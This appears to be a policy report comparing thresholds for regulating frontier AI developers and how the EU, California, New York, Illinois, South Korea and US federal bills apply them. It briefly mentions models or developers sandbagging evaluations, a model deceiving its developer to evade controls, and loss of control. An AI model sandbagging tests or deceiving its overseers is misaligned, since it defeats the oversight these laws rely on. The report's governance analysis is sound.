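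### How firms behave near size thresholds

If crossing a threshold is expensive, firms have a reason to stay just below it. Economists have studied this effect in France, where many labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these laws using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. In its model, the laws are equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. Its main estimate of the welfare loss is 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if real wages can fall freely.

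A size threshold can also discourage innovation. A firm with 48 employees that invents a successful product may need to hire more people to make it, and the cost of passing 50 employees reduces the reward for inventing it. *The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that French firms just below the threshold were less likely to innovate, and that their innovation responded less to increases in demand. These findings qualify Ball's earlier argument that a company's wish to grow limits its incentive to stay below a size threshold.

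The effect on AI developers would depend on how much the duties cost. For a laboratory with a payroll of $300 million, a cost like that of the French laws would be $6.9 million a year. The hypothetical duties in the earlier example would cost $1.5 million a year, or 0.5% of payroll, and a cost that small is unlikely to stop the laboratory from growing. The French evidence also comes from many mostly ordinary firms, while only a few AI companies would be near a $1 billion threshold.

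Some companies might change the timing of their spending instead. A laboratory that had spent $950 million by December could postpone a $100 million project until January. If the rest of its budget stayed the same, it would be covered the following year, so postponing the project would only delay its duties.

Thresholds in dollars also need updating. In 2010 the US Congress applied stricter supervision to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and in 2018 it raised that threshold to $250 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect entity-based thresholds to need fewer changes than model-based ones, and the bank threshold did last eight years. But AI budgets may grow much faster than bank assets. If they do, a fixed $1 billion threshold would soon cover many more companies.

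### Tests for dangerous capabilities

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines capability thresholds as abilities, specified in advance, at which a model needs additional safety measures. One might be the ability to give a novice working instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Such abilities are a better guide to risk than compute, but an imperfect one, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well society can defend itself.

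In principle, a regulator could set a limit on the risk itself. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether a company may release a model, but recommend using them to help choose capability thresholds. A regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out how a model could contribute to harm, and then identify the capability that would push the risk above that limit.

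Evaluators can test for dangerous abilities with question sets, simulated tasks or red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke harmful behaviour. They can also run an uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes methods for testing cyber abilities as fairly mature. Tests for manipulation and loss of human control are at an early stage.

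The result also depends on how the evaluator runs the test. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a simulated server on each independent attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 40% in ten attempts and 92% in fifty. A law that set the threshold at a 50% chance of success would need to specify the number of attempts, the tools available to the model and the time allowed. Otherwise a developer could stay below the threshold by choosing conditions that make success unlikely. Vanschoren wants standard procedures partly because providers may make their models underperform on purpose.

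These tests have limited use as a legal trigger because a developer can't run them until some version of the model exists. Dangerous abilities may appear during training, when, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, they are hardest to assess. If the duty to protect a model's weights began only after a failed test, a thief could steal the weights before then.

Small developers may also be unable to run the tests. Developer D, the university consortium, may have no specialists in biological weapons and no money for an uplift study with hundreds of volunteers. If a law applied only to models with dangerous abilities, D would still need to find out whether its model had them, so the cost of testing would fall on developers that the law was meant to exempt.

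To limit the cost, Vanschoren, like Mougan and colleagues, proposes starting with cheap screening. All general-purpose models would be tested for overall ability, with some checks for manipulation and loss of control. Tests for particular dangers would follow for models that scored above a minimum, raised concerns or were intended for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis. Shared testing facilities and free, open benchmarks could reduce the cost further. But a model with modest general abilities can still be dangerous in one field, so a screen that measured only general ability could miss it.

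Capability thresholds can also discourage testing. If finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one or not to disclose what it finds. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful while the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these models. They accept that a law might reasonably cover any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities, but advise caution.

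Developers have less incentive to avoid looking for dangerous capabilities if compute triggers the duty to test and capability determines only the safeguards, as Koessler and colleagues also recommend. They then have to test any model above the compute threshold, whether or not they expect to find a danger, though they can still choose not to test models below it.

A capability threshold can also compare models with one another. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on general benchmarks, so the threshold moves as models improve. They acknowledge that thresholds based on compute, revenue or spending are easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why regulation uses them more often.

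### Reach and the risks of wide use

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who only reads an article it wrote. Counting indirect exposure would include almost every internet user. The study, also for the Joint Research Centre, does not represent the European Commission's position.

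The AI Act already treats a model's reach as relevant to systemic risk. When the Commission decides whether to classify a model as posing such a risk, it must consider how many registered users the model has. It must also presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The study proposes a way to count the people who actually use a model.

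Under this proposal, companies that make models available to many people, including cloud companies that host models made by others, would report monthly user numbers for each model. They would count registered users who sent more than a set number of requests, and use IP addresses to estimate the number of unregistered ones. Companies that offer a model through an API would count the accounts that used it. The regulator would add up the figures for each model across all companies.

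One of those accounts may belong to an app with a million users. Röttger and colleagues would therefore require the app's operator, if it had enough users, to report them separately. They expect the reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. The threshold for treating a model's reach as a systemic risk would probably be in the millions.

The researchers reject public information such as downloads and news coverage, because it doesn't show how many people use a model in a given month. They also reject surveys, since most people don't know which version of a model they are using. The regulator must therefore rely on the companies' own figures. Counting each version separately also creates a loophole, because a developer with 1.5 million users split equally between two versions would stay below a threshold of one million for both.

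The main risk that grows with a model's reach is bias. Even a model that is not especially capable might favour one side of a political debate, reinforce gender stereotypes in the stories it writes or give misleading answers about climate change. If it changed the opinion of one user in a thousand, it would influence 50 people out of 50,000 users, or 50,000 people out of 50 million.

Reach is a much weaker indicator of catastrophic risk, because a terrorist needs only one account. Röttger and colleagues say that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that the harms of wide use are almost certainly occurring already. A reach threshold therefore suits duties to test for bias better than duties to prevent the theft of a model's weights. Röttger and colleagues also caution that a reach threshold could weaken the law's focus on the most capable models and require regulators to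 develop a second kind of expertise.

### Five developers under five thresholds

The table applies an illustrative threshold of each kind to the five hypothetical developers. In this example, only A's model and E's distilled model can break into banking software. B's research budget is based on Appenzeller and Perault's estimate that as much as 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final run. If B's final run cost $200 million and made up a tenth of the total, B spent $2 billion, which is entered as one year's spending. The other budgets and the user numbers are invented.

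| Developer | Compute above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $1 billion | AI research above $1 billion a year | Dangerous capability | More than 1 million monthly users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: established laboratory | Yes (5×10^26) | Yes ($20 billion) | Yes ($8 billion) | Yes | Yes (80 million) |
| B: new laboratory | Yes (2×10^26) | No (none) | Yes ($2 billion) | No | No (200,000) |
| C: retailer | No (10^24) | Yes ($50 billion) | No ($100 million) | No | Yes (15 million) |
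| D: university consortium | No (6×10^24) | No (none) | No ($20 million) | No | No (2,000) |
| E: start-up that distils | No (5×10^24) | No ($5 million) | No ($30 million) | Yes | No (50,000) |

Thresholds based on compute or research spending cover A and B, the two developers working at the frontier. If B had trained the same model with a budget of $700 million, the compute threshold would still cover it, but the spending threshold would not. Thresholds based on revenue or reach cover A and C, because they depend on how many customers a company has. C's shopping assistant could spread bias among 15 million people, but nothing in the table suggests that it could help cause a catastrophe.

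Only the capability threshold covers E, and only if someone tests E's model. The other four thresholds would not require E to test it. The capability threshold also leaves out B, which makes sense for costly safeguards that B's model does not need, but less sense for the duty to test, because without a test nobody would know that B's model was safe in this respect.

### Joining tests with "and" or "or"

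A law that joins two thresholds with "and" applies only to developers that meet both, so it never covers more developers than either threshold would alone. If the law uses "or" instead, meeting one threshold is enough, so it never covers fewer. In the table, "compute and revenue" covers only A, while "compute or revenue" covers A, B and C.

Whether a law joins thresholds with "and" or "or" also determines which mistakes are more common. Suppose each of two thresholds misses 20% of dangerous developers and wrongly covers 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. A law that applies only to developers who meet both thresholds would miss 36% of the dangerous ones and cover 1% of the harmless ones. A law that applies to developers who meet either threshold would miss 4% of the dangerous ones and cover 19% of the harmless ones. Real thresholds are often related, as compute and spending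 are, so the differences would usually be smaller.

Legislators who worry about burdening start-ups tend to prefer an "and" rule, which covers a model only if it meets both of two thresholds. California's SB 1047, for example, came to combine a training cost of more than $100 million with a compute threshold of more than 10^26 operations. At the price that Erben and colleagues cite, about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, $100 million buys about 1.4×10^26 FLOP. The cost condition would therefore exempt a run of 1.2×10^26 FLOP, and larger runs as computing became cheaper. An "and" rule is also easier to evade, because a developer need only stay below one of the two thresholds.

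Joining thresholds with "or" is more useful when they detect different dangers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a law on audits could use one threshold for general ability and others for particular risks, and apply to any model that meets at least one. The law would then cover a specialised biology model that scored poorly on general tests. Of the five developers, "compute or dangerous capability" covers A, B and E but not the retailer or the universities. To apply it to E, however, the regulator would need an inexpensive screening test, a report from an outside researcher or the power to order a test.

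Brundage and colleagues also discuss letting technically skilled regulators grant exemptions quickly, which would leave fewer harmless developers covered by a broad rule. An "or" rule with quick exemptions would fit Schauer's point that officials can narrow a rule more easily than they can extend it. The regulator would need enough staff to decide requests promptly, because a start-up waiting months for an exemption would bear much of the burden the exemption was meant to remove.

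## How enacted laws grade duties by model and developer

Legislators have mostly combined these thresholds. The EU AI Act sorts models into tiers, mainly by training compute, regardless of the developer's revenue. California, New York and Illinois use compute to decide which developers to cover, and revenue to decide which of them owe the heavier duties. South Korea also has a compute threshold, but its fines are much smaller. As of December 2026, the European, Californian and South Korean laws are in force, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

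All three state laws are fairly modest. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while those that matched what the industry already does became law.

### The European Union's tiers

The lowest tier covers models too small or too narrow to count as general-purpose, normally those trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. Their developers have no duties under the Act's rules on general-purpose models, but its rules on use still apply. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, using AI to make non-consensual intimate images. It also classifies job-application sorting software as high-risk.

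Article 53 of the Act gives providers of general-purpose models four main duties. They must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties requires a provider to look for dangerous capabilities. Developer C (the retailer) and Developer E (the start-up that distils) would owe them if they offered language models with broad abilities in the EU, with some relief for open models.

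Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Developers A and B, whose models are well above 10^25 FLOP, would have all these duties.

Providers can contest the presumption that models above 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can also designate models below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It could use this power to place the strictest duties on E if somebody showed that E's student model was as capable as the leading ones. A designated provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months and with new reasons. None of the three state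 laws gives an official a similar power to designate models.

The Act has no revenue threshold for either tier of general-purpose model. Its preamble says that compliance should take account of a provider's size and that small and medium-sized firms should have simplified ways to comply. This affects how much work a small provider must do but does not exempt it. The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For A, with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million. B has no revenue, so its maximum is €15 million. When small firms break the Act's rules on AI systems, however, their maximum fine is the lower of a percentage of turnover and a fixed amount.

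The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. It can demand documents, test a model itself and ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and it can fine providers that refuse. Providers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### California's two groups of developers

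California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model and has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to do so. So a hospital supplier that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model with 10^22 operations is not a frontier developer.

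A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue, from any line of business, in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A laboratory with no sales would therefore count as large if a retailer like C owned it.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report, which could fit on one page, gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the model's supported languages and output types, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. It may not retaliate against employees working on such risks who report a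 serious danger or a violation of the law.

Large frontier developers have much heavier duties. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it at least once a year. The framework must explain how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what they do if it could, how they protect unreleased weights and how they use outside assessors. Their transparency reports must also summarise their risk assessments and describe the role of any outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, including unreleased models.

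SB 53 leaves developers to set their own thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release, and the state can penalise them for breaking those thresholds. If a developer promises in its framework to delay any model that can give a novice working instructions for a biological weapon, and then releases such a model, the attorney general can sue. If it promises only to "consider appropriate measures", the attorney general has much less to enforce. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

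John Bailey defends this kind of law in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states' laws published by AEI, a free-market think tank. He calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a reasonable argument against detailed testing rules, which can become obsolete within a year. It is less persuasive as a reason to let each company set its own limits on acceptable risk, since those limits need not change with every new model.

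Only large frontier developers face the statute's civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. If B failed to report an incident, it would break the law, but the attorney general could not seek that penalty. An employee who suffered retaliation could still sue B. For A, $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue, so bad publicity or lost customers would probably deter it more than a single penalty.

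The high revenue threshold keeps compliance costs small relative to a firm's revenue. If the full set of duties cost the $1.5 million a year assumed earlier, a developer with just over $500 million in revenue would spend 0.3% of it on compliance. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) says that only a few companies may currently meet both the compute and revenue thresholds. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

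#### What counts as an incident

The statute defines a critical safety incident narrowly, as one of four kinds of event. Theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control over the model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm also counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Finally, it counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

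If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of A's best model and nobody was hurt, the statute's wording would not require A to report the theft as a critical safety incident. The same is true if the model broke into another company's database without deceiving A, injuring anyone or causing damage on a catastrophic scale. These are the events a government could learn most from before a disaster. The narrow definition spares developers from reporting trivial faults, but it also leaves out serious warnings.

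Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### New York's amendments

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes that lawmakers would make later. She signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

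New York's original RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered some models distilled from frontier models. The amendments removed the cost condition and the distillation clause. Hochul said the changes were meant to bring New York's approach closer to California's SB 53, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. SB 53's definition of a frontier model has neither provision.

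Deleting the cost condition extends the law to more models, including those trained with just over 10^26 operations for less than $100 million. B's run would cost about $140 million at the price used earlier for SB 1047, but falling prices would bring a run of that size below $100 million in a little over a year. Deleting the distillation clause narrows the law, because a student model now counts only if its own developer used more than 10^26 operations, however capable its teacher was.

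The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no third-party audits or whistleblower protections, and its fines are lower than those in the original proposal, according to MultiState. The amended text otherwise follows SB 53 closely, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million and most of the same duties for each group. Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Act also exempts certain academic research.

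New York requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so, while California allows 15 days from discovery. In practice, a developer subject to both laws would follow New York's deadline, since it can easily send the same report to both states.

The RAISE Act also creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large frontier developers cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with this office that names their main owners and contacts. They must renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Filing is closer to registration than to a licence, because the Act does not make it conditional on a safety test.

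New York's new office can issue regulations to implement the law, and can consider requiring covered developers to report or publish more if this would help safety and transparency. These requirements would not need another statute, but the Act does not expressly let the office change the thresholds. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, only large frontier developers can be penalized.

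### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's law, usually called SB 315, passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. It adopts the same two thresholds as the other states, along with New York's 72-hour deadline and maximum penalties. It also protects whistleblowers, requires large developers to renew a disclosure statement every year, and imposes fees to fund its administration.

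The Illinois law's main addition is a yearly audit. Of the three states, only Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The firm describes Illinois's whistleblower rules as stronger than California's, but several of the provisions it mentions, including anonymous reporting with monthly updates, are also in California's SB 53.

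Audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. The duty to publish a framework also begins in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier safety. It also sees unredacted versions of documents the developer published with trade secrets or security details removed.

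The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's transparency and framework duties, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

An auditor can expose a company that breaks its promises but does not decide whether the promises are good enough. Suppose company A's framework requires two days of testing for biological risks before a release. The auditor can confirm that A spent two days on the tests and gave its safety staff the authority to stop the release. The statute sets no minimum standard for judging whether two days are enough. The auditor can recommend improvements to how A complies with the law, but that is weaker than a duty to meet an outside safety standard.

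### South Korea's compute criterion

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. A presidential decree under the act sets the compute threshold for its safety duties at 10^26 operations. Under the decree, the duties also depend on whether a system uses the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, so a large training run is not enough by itself to trigger them.

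Companies responsible for these systems have to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. They must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the Ministry of Science and ICT on what they have done. These duties do not depend on revenue, so B could owe them as well as A. A company that ignores an order to correct a violation can be fined up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

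### The laws compared

The table sets out each law's main features. The state entries list the duties of all frontier developers first, then the additional duties of large ones.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose | Broad abilities and, as a guide, more than 10^23 FLOP | Documentation, information for downstream developers, copyright policy, summary of training data | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
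| EU AI Act: systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption) or designation by the Commission | The duties above, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | As above | As above |
| California: SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; large developers also have more than $500 million in revenue | **All:** basic transparency report, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection. **Large:** safety framework, risk summaries | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | January 2026 |
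| New York: RAISE Act | Same as California | **All:** basic transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours. **Large:** safety framework, risk summaries, disclosure statement, fees | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, for large developers only | January 2027 |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Same as California | **All:** basic transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours, whistleblower protection. **Large:** safety framework, risk summaries, disclosure statement, fees, yearly audit | Same as New York | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
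| South Korea: AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations and further conditions | Risk assessment and reduction, incident response | 30 million won | January 2026, with a grace period for fines |

### Where the laws disagree on developers B and D

Developer A owes the strictest duties under the European law and all three state laws. The duties of B, the new laboratory with a 2×10^26 run and no revenue, vary more by jurisdiction. In the EU, B must test its model for systemic risks and reduce them. In the three states, B is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish basic facts about its model and report incidents, but it need not write a safety framework or assess catastrophic risk, so it could release the model without testing it for dangerous capabilities.

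The states' treatment of B is hard to justify by either risk or ability to pay. Its training run was twice the size at which the state laws begin to apply, and in the earlier example it spent $2 billion on research in a year, so it could easily afford a framework and tests.

B's lighter treatment might not last long. If B started selling its model in March 2027 and earned $600 million by the end of the year, it would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. By that date, it would have sold the model for ten months without a compulsory safety framework. Illinois's audit duty would begin at the end of March 2028. If B instead gave the model away or kept it for internal research, the lighter treatment could last indefinitely.

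For D, the university consortium, the EU is again stricter, but the difference is smaller. If D put a broadly capable language model on the European market, it would normally owe the duties for general-purpose models. Using the model only for research before release would not trigger them. In the three states D owes nothing, because its training run is 6% of the threshold. New York's academic exemption makes no difference for a model this small.

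The EU and the three states would differ more over D if the consortium trained a larger model. If it used 1.5×10^25 FLOP, two and a half times as much as for its current model, the EU would presume systemic risk and the three states would still impose no duties. Models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP can therefore face Europe's strictest duties and none of the states' frontier duties. By 2026 many models in this range were no longer close to the frontier, which is an argument for raising the European threshold but does not justify the states' treatment of B, whose model is above both thresholds.

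### The first year of SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge a law that had been in effect for a month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* called the law a critical first step but treated basic questions about its implementation as open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents.

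SB 53's clearest effect so far has been on other legislatures. According to Carnegie's study, it inspired the laws in New York and Illinois, and the nearly identical wording of the three statutes supports this. Large developers that operate in all three states can reuse much of the same paperwork. But the law's influence on other states does not show that it has made any model safer.

Evidence on safety is harder to obtain, partly because of the law's timetable. The Office of Emergency Services must report annually on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general on whistleblower reports, but only from 1 January 2027. Both reports will contain only anonymised and combined information. The underlying reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can read a company's published framework but cannot check it against the incidents the company has reported.

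*Trust but Verify* also says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. SB 53's narrow definition of these incidents is one obstacle. If the first official report listed none, that could mean that nothing serious had happened, that developers had failed to report incidents or that the events did not meet the definition. A low count would be more informative if developers also had to report near misses, such as stolen weights or a model's unauthorised access to outside systems.

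A second weakness of SB 53 is verification. The law takes its approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which based its principles on the motto "trust but verify". *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify. The group expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The critique also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed SB 53, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

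The Carnegie study is more favourable to the law, though it too says California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. The study discloses that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic and another to the Office of Emergency Services, which administers much of the law, and that Dean Ball, who advised on the study, now works at OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in the subject. This does not refute the study's conclusions, but it is a reason to want evidence from people with no connection to the companies or the state.

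California began to address verification in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, which establishes a framework for independent audits of AI systems and models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, the laws are meant to keep companies from being the only ones evaluating their own technology. SB 53 still does not require frontier developers to commission audits. Wiener had predicted in February that such a requirement might return under the state's next governor.

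On 18 November California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Safety standards would go beyond SB 53, which leaves each large developer to set its own. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. It must consider how easily developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The legislature would then decide whether to change the thresholds.

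## Federal bills in the United States and the dispute over their scope

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier AI. Two proposals from 2026 would cover different sets of developers. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act has three tiers of duties, and a developer reaches the upper two only if it exceeds both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold. The AI company Anthropic proposes a single tier with a lower compute threshold, and developers above it would need to exceed only one of two financial thresholds. Whether a developer must exceed both financial thresholds or only one matters most for a company that spends heavily but has no revenue.

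### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The table lists the financial test for each tier and the duties that tier adds to those of the tier below.

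| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the past 36 months | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | Public report on each new or substantially modified frontier model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; yearly compliance audit; registration and fees; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
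| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Continuing assessment by a federally licensed verifier, with reports at least every six months |

The thresholds for a large developer, spread evenly over three years, come to about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending a year. Duties costing $1.5 million a year, as in the earlier example, would equal less than 0.5% of that spending. The totals include the developer's affiliates, but the definition of an affiliate mentions only control through an intermediary, so it is unclear whether a parent company that owns a laboratory directly would count. Spending on security and evaluation also counts, so a developer that spends more on them reaches the spending threshold slightly sooner.

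The top two tiers differ mainly in what an outsider examines. In the earlier example, a framework requires two days of biological testing. A large developer's auditor would only confirm that the tests took two days, as in Illinois, while a very large developer's verifier would judge whether two days are enough. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier would need some estimate of how likely a disaster is. Koessler and colleagues considered such estimates too unreliable to be the only basis for release decisions.

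Even the lowest tier is stricter than its equivalent in the state laws in two respects. Any frontier developer, not only a large one, could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day that each violation continues. Developers would also have to report stolen weights or loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt, which California's law does not require.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. The suspension order would also apply to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, unless the order provided otherwise. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted in concert with them, so it probably would not bind a start-up like E that distilled the model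 independently.

The FRONTIER Act lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The official must take account of improvements in algorithmic efficiency, even though these are a reason to lower the compute threshold. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the strongest proposal Congress has produced on frontier AI but wants the compute threshold to be adjustable in both directions. He also wants the bill to cover models that score high enough on benchmarks of dangerous capabilities, regardless of training compute.

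### Why the sponsors moved away from revenue alone

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft classed a frontier developer as large if its annual revenue exceeded $500 million. This would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, among others, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The draft had no separate tier for very large developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, every large developer would have needed a licensed verifier to check both its compliance and the adequacy of its framework.

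The sponsors' summary of the July bill does not explain why they added a spending test. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, came closest to giving a reason when he said that tying coverage to substantial investment in AI research would let smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with "unnecessary federal red tape" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

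The change adds some companies to the "large" category and removes others. A laboratory with $40 million in revenue and $900 million in AI spending each year would not have been large under the draft, but would be under the bill. A software company with $600 million in revenue that spent $200 million a year on AI would have been large under the draft, if it had trained a frontier model, but would not be under the bill. The new test therefore depends less on past sales and more on how much AI work a company does, although the remaining revenue condition exempts laboratories that have not started selling.

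The sponsors also narrowed the most demanding duty, the requirement to use a licensed verifier. Under the draft, it would have applied to a developer with $800 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending a year. The same developer would need only a compliance audit under the bill, because its three-year totals of $2.4 billion and $6 billion fall short of both thresholds for a very large developer.

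### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals mainly for the US government (Anthropic, 2026). It would cover developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, if their annual revenue from AI exceeds $500 million or their annual budget for AI research and development exceeds $1 billion. Anthropic also suggests that a capability threshold may become appropriate if dangerous models become cheaper to train, and wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

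Covered developers would have to test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that could worsen the other three. They would publish a safety framework and a risk report every six months, protect their models against theft and hire an independent evaluator to review their risk assessments.

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill in Congress. In CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a company spokesperson says the bill represents the framework's proposals. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the $500 million and $1 billion thresholds to the framework rather than the draft bill. The bill probably has the same financial test as the framework.

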